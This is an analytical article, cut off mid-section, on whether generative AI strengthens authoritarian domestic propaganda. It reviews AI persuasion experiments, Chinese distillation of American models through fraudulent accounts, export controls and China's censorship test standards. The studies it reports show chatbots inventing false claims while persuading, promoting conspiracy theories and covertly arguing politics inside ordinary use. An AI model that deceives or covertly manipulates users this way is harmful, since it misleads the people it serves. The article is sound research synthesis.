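# Generative AI as a breakthrough in authoritarian propaganda: the argument and the evidence

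## The 2023 argument and its premises

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. It became a subject of wide public debate, including about propaganda, after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national-security think tank in Washington, argued that the worst effects would fall on the populations of autocracies, above all China and Russia, and that people were worrying about the wrong audience. They wrote that generative AI could bring "a historic breakthrough in brainwashing" in autocracies.

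Drexel and Withers made the case in *Generative AI could be an authoritarian breakthrough in brainwashing*, a short opinion essay for The Hill, a Washington political news outlet. CNAS dates it 26 February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. Drexel was then an associate fellow working on AI and national security, and had studied Chinese authoritarian technologies at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Withers was a research assistant working on AI safety and stability.

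Readers sometimes confuse this essay with *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), which Drexel wrote with Hannah Kelley and published in the magazine Foreign Affairs on 30 May. Drexel and Kelley argue that AI accidents are most likely in China because of a loose safety culture, reckless ambition, a record of mismanaged crises and "disaster amnesia", their term for the state's habit of suppressing the memory of past accidents. They mention censorship and surveillance, but their argument does not involve AI-made propaganda.

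### Models, weights and two kinds of propaganda

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns by predicting what comes next in that text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, which requests it refuses, and how persuasively it writes.

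Training produces an enormous set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it cut off a customer, or it can publish them. Anyone can download, run and alter a model with published weights, known as an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. A government that has the weights can redo the post-training to suit itself, which is why so much of the 2023 argument depends on who obtains them.

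Domestic propaganda is a state's attempt to shape the beliefs or conduct of its own population through communication. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert, effort to sway an audience, most often a foreign one. The same AI model could serve both, but under very different conditions. A covert operator abroad has to hide and compete with a free press, while a government at home owns or supervises most of the channels and can punish people who dispute its messages. Evidence about one therefore does not necessarily apply to the other.

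### "Brainwashing"

Drexel and Withers never define "brainwashing", though the word is in their title. The historian Daniel Pick, in *The history of brainwashing*, credits the American journalist Edward Hunter with coining "or, more accurately" popularising it in September 1950, during the first year of the Korean War. Hunter had worked in wartime intelligence and afterwards with the CIA. His article in the Miami News described "brain-washing" tactics that forced Chinese people into the Communist Party. Fred Shapiro of Yale, in *Antedating of "Brainwashing"* (2014), found that newspapers had used the phrase since the beginning of 1950 in a different Chinese Communist sense, publicly confessing one's faults.

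Hunter presented it as a translation of the Chinese *xinao*, "wash brain". How old the Chinese expression is, and which language borrowed from which, scholars still dispute. Language Log's *The conceptual origins of "brainwashing"* introduces a long study of the question that the sinologist Wolfgang Behr published in 2025. In a comment there, Perry Link, another scholar of China, recalls a reformer of the late Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912, who wanted the Chinese to wash their own brains so as to adapt to the West. (Link could not remember who it was.)

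The classic study of brainwashing is Robert Jay Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). Lifton, a psychiatrist, based it on research in Hong Kong in 1954–55 with forty people, Chinese and Western, who had been through the process. He rejected the popular picture of an "all-powerful, irresistible, unfathomable, and magical" method of controlling minds, and he thought the word "brainwashing" imprecise and of doubtful use. But the practice it referred to was real. Lifton called it thought reform, after the Chinese government's own name for the programme, and found two elements in it: confession, in which people exposed and renounced their past and present "evil", and re-education, which remade them in the Communist image. Officials applied it in prisons, universities, offices and peasant organisations, using physical as well as emotional pressure.

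Thought reform worked on people who could not easily leave, and other people carried it out at close quarters, so it does not closely resemble publishing a great many articles. A text generator supplies words but no coercion. "Brainwashing" is also a long-standing political insult. *The Political Myth of 'Brainwashing'* gives the examples of mainland Chinese citizens, whose opponents say they were brainwashed into nationalism, and Hong Kong protesters, whose opponents say they were brainwashed by Western media or governments. Without a definition, it is hard to know whether a breakthrough would require more people to believe the official line, or whether it would be enough for them to keep quiet or for the state to say the same things for less money.

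### The argument in five premises

The essay runs to well under a thousand words and its authors do not number their steps. Set out in order, they are these:

1. Generative AI makes compelling content cheap and plentiful. ChatGPT had shown, in early 2023, that a machine could compose essays, poetry and computer code with what the authors call "eerily human-like capabilities".
2. Autocracies direct far more propaganda at their own people than at foreigners. Open societies receive "only a small fraction" of what Beijing and Moscow put out at home.
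3. These governments have the money, the organisation and the will. Drexel and Withers point to a "dizzying array" of agencies with budgets of several billion dollars a year, which compete to build digital propaganda tools, and to an instruction about AI and public opinion that China's leader Xi Jinping gave in 2019.
4. Nobody independent stands in the way. Democracies have communities of technologists who fight online manipulation, whereas an autocrat can turn the whole power of the state to making manipulation work better.
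5. The models will reach these governments. Building one takes enormous resources but copying it costs very little, so it is an attractive thing to steal. American firms may sell the technology, as they earlier sold equipment and services that helped China build its censorship and surveillance. And some developers give models away. The essay's examples are Meta's OPT-175B (misprinted as "OBT-175B") and BLOOM, a multilingual model that the AI company Hugging Face helped to launch.

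Drexel and Withers conclude from this that China and Russia are ripe for the breakthrough, and that the results will include human rights abuses, international catastrophes and more firmly entrenched despots. They expect other would-be tyrants to adopt China's methods as it exports them.

If all five premises are true, autocracies will be able to make much more propaganda, of decent quality, for less money. Concluding that this propaganda will brainwash people, on almost any meaning of the word, requires the further premise that it changes what people under these governments believe or do more than existing propaganda already does. The essay assumes this premise without arguing for it.

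This is a substantial assumption, because the second premise arguably undercuts it. If Beijing already fills its citizens' newspapers, screens and phones, one more article is worth less there than abroad, where a shortage of fluent writers did hold propagandists back. The Chinese Communist Party, however, does not believe that it has saturated its audience. *AI-Powered Propaganda and the CCP's Plans for Next-Generation "Thought Management"* (2020), analyst Devin Thorne's review of Chinese official and academic writing, found a Party worried about its weak grip on online opinion and about content that arrives late and fails to interest anyone. If quality and timing are what limit the Party's propaganda, generative AI might well help, but the argument would then depend far more on the persuasiveness of its output than on the volume.

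The recommendations mostly concern supply too. Drexel and Withers want AI companies to secure generative models as a technology that could fuel despotism, and to stop open-sourcing the technical details of their most advanced models. They want the US government to spell out the technology's strategic importance, restrict exports of cutting-edge models to untrustworthy partners, and reserve federal research money for trusted recipients with strong security. They also want the United States and its allies to invest "aggressively" in counter-propaganda at home and inside autocracies. Apart from the counter-propaganda, these measures all work by restricting access to Western models, so their value depends on the assumption that autocrats need those models.

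### What the essay offers as evidence

Opinion pieces often have few numbers, but it is a notable gap that Drexel and Withers cite no measurement of persuasion. The usual measure is the persuasive effect, the average change in agreement that a message or conversation causes, in percentage points against a control group. Later experiments did measure this for AI-written propaganda, but the one described in Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda* tested Americans reading foreign propaganda. The discussion in Washington had the same foreign focus. Testimony to a Senate forum in November 2023, published as Brookings' *Propaganda, foreign interference, and generative AI* (2023), treated the danger as foreign interference, much as Drexel and Withers had complained that everyone did.

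They do the same at one important point in their own essay. They mention targeted advertising and "precision propaganda techniques" when they discuss influence operations against the United States, but they don't mention targeting when they turn to the home populations. Yet personalisation, or fitting a message to what is known about its recipient, is probably the best answer to the worry about saturation, since a state that already reaches everyone could still gain by telling each person something different.

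Thorne had collected evidence for this three years earlier. In the plans he describes, AI would first monitor websites, forums and social media for early signs of unrest and build profiles of people's "ideological behavior". It would then help state journalists produce material faster. Finally, it would send each reader content chosen by "interest tags" and reading habits, with "personalized countermeasures" for those whose profile showed "ideological confusion". This last idea is closer to the re-education Lifton described than anything in the essay. Thorne's sources are plans and academic proposals, however, and some of their writers feared that giving people what interests them would create echo chambers or crowd out ideology.

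The essay's Russian example does not fit its thesis. Drexel and Withers write that Vladimir Putin "doubled down" on AI-enabled propaganda after invading Ukraine, and they cite a fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to call on Ukrainians to surrender. Because the video was aimed at Ukrainians, it is evidence that Russia is willing to use synthetic media in war, but it is not evidence of what Russians see at home. The essay gives no other Russian case, so its argument about domestic use depends almost entirely on China.

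For China the main exhibit is Xi's instruction. According to Drexel and Withers, Xi "ordered his party-state to leverage AI" so as to "comprehensively increase" the Party's ability to mold public opinion. The occasion was a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on 25 January 2019. All seven members of its Standing Committee attended, Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported, and the session included a visit to the Party newspaper People's Daily. There they saw its "central kitchen", a hub that prepares material for distribution across many channels. (This is one way of making state-coordinated media: news text that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it.)

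Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *支书参阅* (2019), a bulletin for student Party-branch secretaries, contains the full Chinese text of Xi's speech. The relevant sentence is milder than the essay's version. Xi calls on his listeners to "explore" (*tansuo*) the use of AI in gathering, producing, distributing and receiving news and in handling feedback, to steer "algorithms" by mainstream values, and to raise the Party's ability to "guide" public opinion across the board. Hong Kong Free Press explains that "mainstream" here means the Party's own priorities. The essay's words "comprehensively increase" match Thorne's 2020 English translation, and Drexel and Withers may well have taken them from there. Thorne, however, keeps "explore" and uses "lead" where they use "mold".

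AI was also a minor theme that day. Xi's subject was the merging of old and new media, and he named AI only twice, once in a list of technologies alongside 5G and cloud computing. The official English report, *Xi urges greater use of new media* (Xu and Cao, 2019), does not mention it. In January 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT, "algorithms" would mainly have meant the systems that select which stories appear on a phone.

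Even so, the essay's reading is more exaggerated than wrong. Xi told the Politburo that the Party could not stay in power for long unless it mastered the internet. He also asked the Politburo to turn the state's "big data" on social governance into an advantage in shaping opinion, which is a stronger statement of intent than the line Drexel and Withers chose. Officials acted on this intent, at least on paper. According to Thorne, the Central Propaganda Department and several ministries issued a document in August 2019 that repeated Xi's wording about AI and added a call for "personal customization".

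Will and money alone do not determine how political elites use generative AI. In *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism*, Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley (2026) draw on 93 interviews about six weakening democracies, including Hungary and Nigeria, and report that elites there differ in how far they adopt the technology and what they do with it. The researchers also criticize scholars for often assuming that generative AI is transformative and overlooking the political and economic structures that shape propaganda. Their cases are not full autocracies, but the criticism applies fairly well to the 2023 essay.

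### How Drexel's view developed

Drexel returned to the subject in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a CNAS report on American and Chinese competition in AI. The report includes propaganda and censorship in a longer list of issues about state power. His remedies have also changed. He urges the United States to widen its technical lead and develop an attractive vision of "techno-democracy". He also proposes an innovation fund, shared with partner nations, to match 15 percent of China's estimated annual spending on techno-authoritarian procurement.

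By June 2026 he had moved to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), he writes that Party-aligned research centres are developing AI propaganda and censorship tools of "unprecedented sophistication", and that these tools will soon spread abroad if they have not already. He does not name any of the centres or tools, and again gives no measure of the tools' effect on anyone.

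In 2023 Drexel and Withers feared that American models would leak to Beijing. The biggest change is that Drexel now describes Chinese labs that tend to trail American ones by just months, and cheap Chinese open models that comply with the Party's rules and are winning users in other countries. He still wants Washington to curb American companies' help to China's AI industry. But the Chinese government now has capable models built by Chinese companies, a route the 2023 essay did not list, and export controls on finished American models can do little about that.

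## How well AI persuades, and what makes it persuasive

Drexel and Withers assumed that AI-written propaganda would change minds. Researchers have since tested AI persuasion many times, mostly in the United States and Britain, and mostly with the same design. Participants rate how far they agree with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read a message or have a conversation that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. A randomly selected control group does something unrelated instead, and the researchers compare the two groups' final ratings.

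A 5-point effect on such a scale can mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. It is not interchangeable with a 5-point effect in studies that count supporters, where it means that five more people in every hundred ended up on the persuader's side.

The experiment on foreign propaganda that Stanford HAI described appeared in 2024, in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, but it used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. Josh Goldstein and colleagues took articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points. About 24 percent of Americans who had read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read the originals and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's versions. When a person edited the prompts or removed the weaker articles, GPT-3's articles could be as persuasive as the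 originals. So AI could write propaganda articles roughly as well as people before ChatGPT existed, which makes propaganda cheaper but not more convincing.

Later studies at first had similar results. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of seven of them, from 2023 to 2025, which found AI about as persuasive as people on average. Results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI wrote a single message or held a conversation.

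### Debaters, canvassers and advertisements

Newer models have been more persuasive than people in live conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, typically for 14 minutes, with either a leading AI model or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the questions, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000.

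AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers. The researchers also estimated individual effects for 275 people in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI average.

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only about a point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of under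 two points either way. This suggests that the AI's advantage depends on writing long replies quickly in a text conversation, and there is no obvious reason to expect it in a slogan or a television bulletin.

The fourth experiment measured donations rather than ratings on a scale, though the stakes were small. After the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years brought in 6.6 pence more per person, and AI brought in 21.3 pence more.

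Political campaigns rely more on advertisements than on skilled debaters, and results comparing AI with ads have also shifted. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found two versions of Anthropic's Claude no more persuasive than videos and campaign ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants. A conversation with AI raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 20 percentage points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 points for AI and 5.9 for video.

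The second comparison is less reliable, because the minimum-wage video failed to load and the researchers had to adapt an estimate from their earlier experiment. Only four of the seven models were tested in the same experiment as a working video. The chatbot conversations also took longer than watching a short clip, with the chatbot typically writing more than 600 words. The experiment therefore does not show that AI persuades better than an advertiser given the same half-minute, though that may not matter to a campaign deciding what to buy.

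### Facts, accurate or not

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) is the most systematic attempt to find out what makes AI persuasive. The study tested 19 models on 707 British political issues in more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, varying the models' training and instructions. The gains below come on top of effects that were mostly between 6 and 10 points.

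| Change | Extra persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Persuasion post-training of open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, against a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

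The persuasion post-training in the third row used a second model, trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's view. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least a dozen replies and the second model selected the one it predicted would shift the person's view most. This made Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist doesn't need the largest models.

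The successful changes all led models to give more information. Models persuaded best when they filled a conversation with claims that a reader could in principle check, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The experiment with the debaters fits this pattern, as slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Making more claims also meant making more false ones. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. The falsehoods do not seem to have made the model more persuasive, since a model explicitly told to fabricate was no more effective, but they did little to make it less persuasive either. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants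 were almost entirely unable to tell when a partner was making things up.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with 3,996 Americans about conspiracy theories that the participants were unsure of. The models could substantially raise belief in the theories as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the models to give only accurate information made the increase much smaller. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. The last two protections depend on whoever controls the model, which for a state chatbot would be the state.

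It is less clear how much of AI's persuasiveness comes from the sheer quantity of information. *Just the Facts* (2026) had an AI talk people out of conspiracy beliefs and removed one ingredient at a time. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the AI supplied facts but had no instruction to persuade, and by only 3.8 points when it supplied no facts. Yet halving the length of the conversation, which cut the number of claims by a third, did not detectably weaken the effect. Most of the effect may come from the first dozen or two claims, which would fit the much larger loss when the debaters' opponent dropped from 37 claims to 12. Chen, Kalla and Le found that the instruction to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's models less so. GPT-4.1's effect fell from about 17 points to 13.

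Facts may also change opinions more than they change behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg and other colleagues measured political attitudes and behaviour after people talked with AI. The conversations did lead people to act, for instance by signing petitions, but those dense with information were less effective at this, and effects on attitudes were a poor predictor of effects on behaviour. The opinion experiments therefore provide little evidence of how much AI would help an autocrat who mostly wants compliance.

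### Personal data

Personalisation looked like the best answer to the objection that autocracies have already saturated their own audiences. So far the experiments give it modest support. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave models each participant's initial attitude and the participant's own explanation of it, and in some versions also used details such as age, gender and party in post-training. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had also found that messages written around a reader's traits and beliefs did hardly better than one generic message. (They found no real benefit from conversation either, and on that the larger study contradicts them.)

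The main evidence on the other side comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans held short online debates with each other or with GPT-4, and some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would move towards its side were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no statistically clear advantage.

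Much of the conflict comes from the study designs. The 81 percent figure compares GPT-4 with personal data against a human without it, so it combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of having the data. It is also a change in odds, which sounds larger than the same result in points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared AI with data against AI without it, in a sample large enough to detect a difference of half a point. The format may also matter, though this is a guess. Salvi's debates had a fixed opening, rebuttal and conclusion, whereas in an open chat people tell the model a lot about what they think, so personal data may add less.

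On balance, the larger study is better evidence of how much more persuasive personal data makes an argument. But it tested only the use of data to tailor the wording, and propagandists can also use data to choose whom to target. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues combined the most effective settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who were initially opposed. Using profiles to find those people, as in the Chinese plans that Thorne collected, could therefore be more effective than tailoring the message to each of them.

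### Getting people to listen

The essay's other argument was about scale. AI can produce almost unlimited text, but people must receive a message before they can accept it, as the political scientist John Zaller pointed out in 1992. Most persuasion experiments skip the first step by paying people to take part. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate how much it costs to get a message to people.

To estimate the cost of persuading people through advertising, they started with a survey effect of about 5 points that was still there five weeks after people watched a video. They divided this by 100 to allow for how little attention real viewers give. At $50 per thousand showings, advertising would cost about $100 per person persuaded. For chatbots, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat. Each conversation cost $3.68, or $74 per person persuaded if it had the full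 5-point effect. Offering people a dollar to talk lowered the cost per person persuaded to $53, and recruiting from a survey panel lowered it to $48.

These assumptions favor the chatbot. They cut the advertising effect by 99 percent, following the most pessimistic of the 12 experts whom Chen and colleagues consulted, but don't discount the chatbot's effect. The median expert thought that real advertisements achieve 14 percent of their survey effect, and with that estimate the same arithmetic gives about $7 per person.

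The bigger difficulty was getting people to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, 73 sent at least two messages. At that rate, Chen and colleagues calculated, advertising to half of all American adults would win over about 57,000 people. The newer, more persuasive models would make each conversation more effective, but they don't make people more eager to have one. A government that owns the channels might pay far less for attention than a campaign that has to buy it.

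Another way to reach unwilling listeners would be to hide the persuasion in a chatbot that people already use for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people. One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The stealth chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

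Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their study is the most realistic test so far and deserves a lot of weight. However, the stealth result reflects both how seldom people raised the policy and how little a disguised argument moved them when they did, so a chatbot that kept bringing up politics might do better, though users would be more likely to notice. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

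Real-world evidence is no more encouraging for propagandists than the experimental evidence. Tadepalli looked for signs that AI persuasion was working in the real world and found none. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects that turning AI's persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

### Warnings

People can guard against persuasion when they know about it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a persuasive chatbot on issues where AI had been persuasive before. Views moved by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its goal. Their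 views moved by only 6.3 points. The label alone probably failed to reduce persuasion because people already knew what it said, since at least 98 percent of every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers or others can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present one side of an issue. This warning reduced the change in attitudes by about 48 percent. Also telling participants which side the model would argue made no detectable difference.

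Knowing only that the persuader is a machine may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026) describes experiments in which every participant talked to an AI, but some believed it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. However, the questions were minor, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and Chen and colleagues found no such difference on immigration.

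A government would be very unlikely to publish its chatbot's instructions, so any protection would have to come from outsiders' warnings or from citizens' existing suspicions.

### How much lasts

Even people who get no warning mostly return to their earlier views. In the Science paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues again surveyed people from their first three experiments, most of them ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared within about four and a half months.

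A rough calculation brings reach, persuasion and persistence together. The effect on a whole population is approximately:

share reached × average shift × share of the shift that lasts

For illustration, the reach figure comes from the paid Meta advertisement, where 73 of 8,253 people, or 0.9 percent, had some sort of conversation. The other two figures come from the follow-up survey, which found a shift of 12.9 points, about a seventh of which lasted.

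0.9% × 12.9 points × 1/7 ≈ 0.017 points

That shift, on a 100-point scale, is far too small for any opinion poll to detect. The estimate is also probably too high, because many of the people who answered the advertisement sent only a couple of messages, whereas the 12.9-point effect came from conversations of about 14 minutes. The lasting shift would be a little under one point if the same conversations reached half the population, and 1.9 points if they reached everyone. This assumes one conversation per person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues consider it an open question whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

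## How authoritarian states obtain AI models and steer what they say

A government that wanted to hold persuasive conversations with half its population would need a capable model that keeps to the official line. Drexel and Withers expected autocracies to steal Western models, buy them or download the ones that developers gave away. Something like each of these has happened, but China has also built strong models of its own, and the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

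### Copying answers instead of weights

The essay in The Hill described theft as copying a finished model, but American companies have mostly complained about distillation. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. The student picks up some of the teacher's skills, and the developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using output to train competing models.

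Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers, and one reseller network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A company's refusal to sell evidently doesn't stop labs from buying access. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also got around its access limits, according to Just Security, a law and policy site.

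The labs mostly wanted skills such as coding and reasoning. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges, but in some of them it had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A US official told Reuters that Washington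 considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai project partly supports both views, because it used an American model's answers to improve what was already a large Chinese model.

Openly released models helped Chinese developers, though the essay's two examples, OPT-175B and BLOOM, mattered little. Both date from 2022, and better open models soon followed. Meta's later Llama models were more useful, and in 2024 Chinese researchers with military links described adapting one for intelligence work.

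By 2026 US policymakers were worried about open models from China. According to Fedasiuk (2026) in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, the release of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 in July compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the United States had neither blacklisted Chinese labs over distillation nor adopted a comprehensive policy on it. An autocracy that cannot build models can now download a Chinese one, whatever American companies do.

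### Export limits

The US government briefly adopted a rule close to what Drexel and Withers had proposed on exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Commerce Department issued on 15 January, would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. It covered only the most advanced closed models. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule excluded models whose weights were freely available to the public.

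Companies never had to comply with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rescission in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) on 13 May, two days before the compliance date. The Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule, and said it would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

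The rule would have made it harder to sell finished models to untrustworthy buyers, but it would not have blocked the two routes that Chinese developers are known to have used: open-weight models, which the rule exempted, and distillation, which requires only a model's answers.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals the use of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. Users of a chatbot never see its weights or source code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department might argue that access is as good as a copy because users can train another model on the answers, a process called distillation, but the essay argues that this would probably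 fail.

The department lifted the order on 30 June and reserved the right to reimpose it, Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reported. The order was prompted by fear of misuse by foreign military intelligence, and experts had warned chiefly of cyberattacks. Propaganda does not seem to have been a reason for it. The administration's later framework for testing advanced models before release is voluntary and excludes open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

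Drexel and Withers valued the American lead because it would give open societies time to understand the technology and reduce its harms. There is still a case for buying that time. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so limiting chips slows both copying and ordinary training. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since it competes with these labs and has long supported export controls. But Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or eliminate the need for advanced computing power.

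A few months' delay does little to limit propaganda, however, because older and smaller models can already be persuasive. A government whose models are a year behind can still produce all the articles and posts it wants. Chips may matter more for delivering propaganda through chatbots, because holding long conversations with hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of computing power. Controls on hardware therefore probably do more than controls on models to slow AI propaganda aimed at a government's own people.

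### Rules and tests in China

A capable model may still produce political content that the state does not want. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. If a service can shape public opinion, its provider must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities.

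TC260-003, a technical standard from early 2024, turned these duties into tests. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many of them political, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A second set contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. A third set contains questions it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

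The standard also covers training data. A company must sample each source before using it and exclude any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. Since the government decides what counts as illegal, the filter removes political dissent along with fraud and pornography.

Such demands may have hindered Chinese companies somewhat, but they clearly did not stop them from building competitive models. Some Western observers had expected the demands to hold China back. *Part One Watch Out Russia and China AI Is a Threat*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, was written soon after Beijing announced its rules. It predicted that the rules would limit China's technological progress and that autocracies would struggle to control generative AI.

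Authoritarian states also seem to have kept control of what the models say. Waight, Yang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *State media control influences large language models*. DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99 percent of their prompts. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from training data and how much from deliberate post-training.

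### State media in ordinary training data

Most of that research, which Nature published in May 2026, concerns models that the Chinese government does not control. Waight and colleagues ran six studies to find out whether state-coordinated media reaches American models through the web text that companies train them on.

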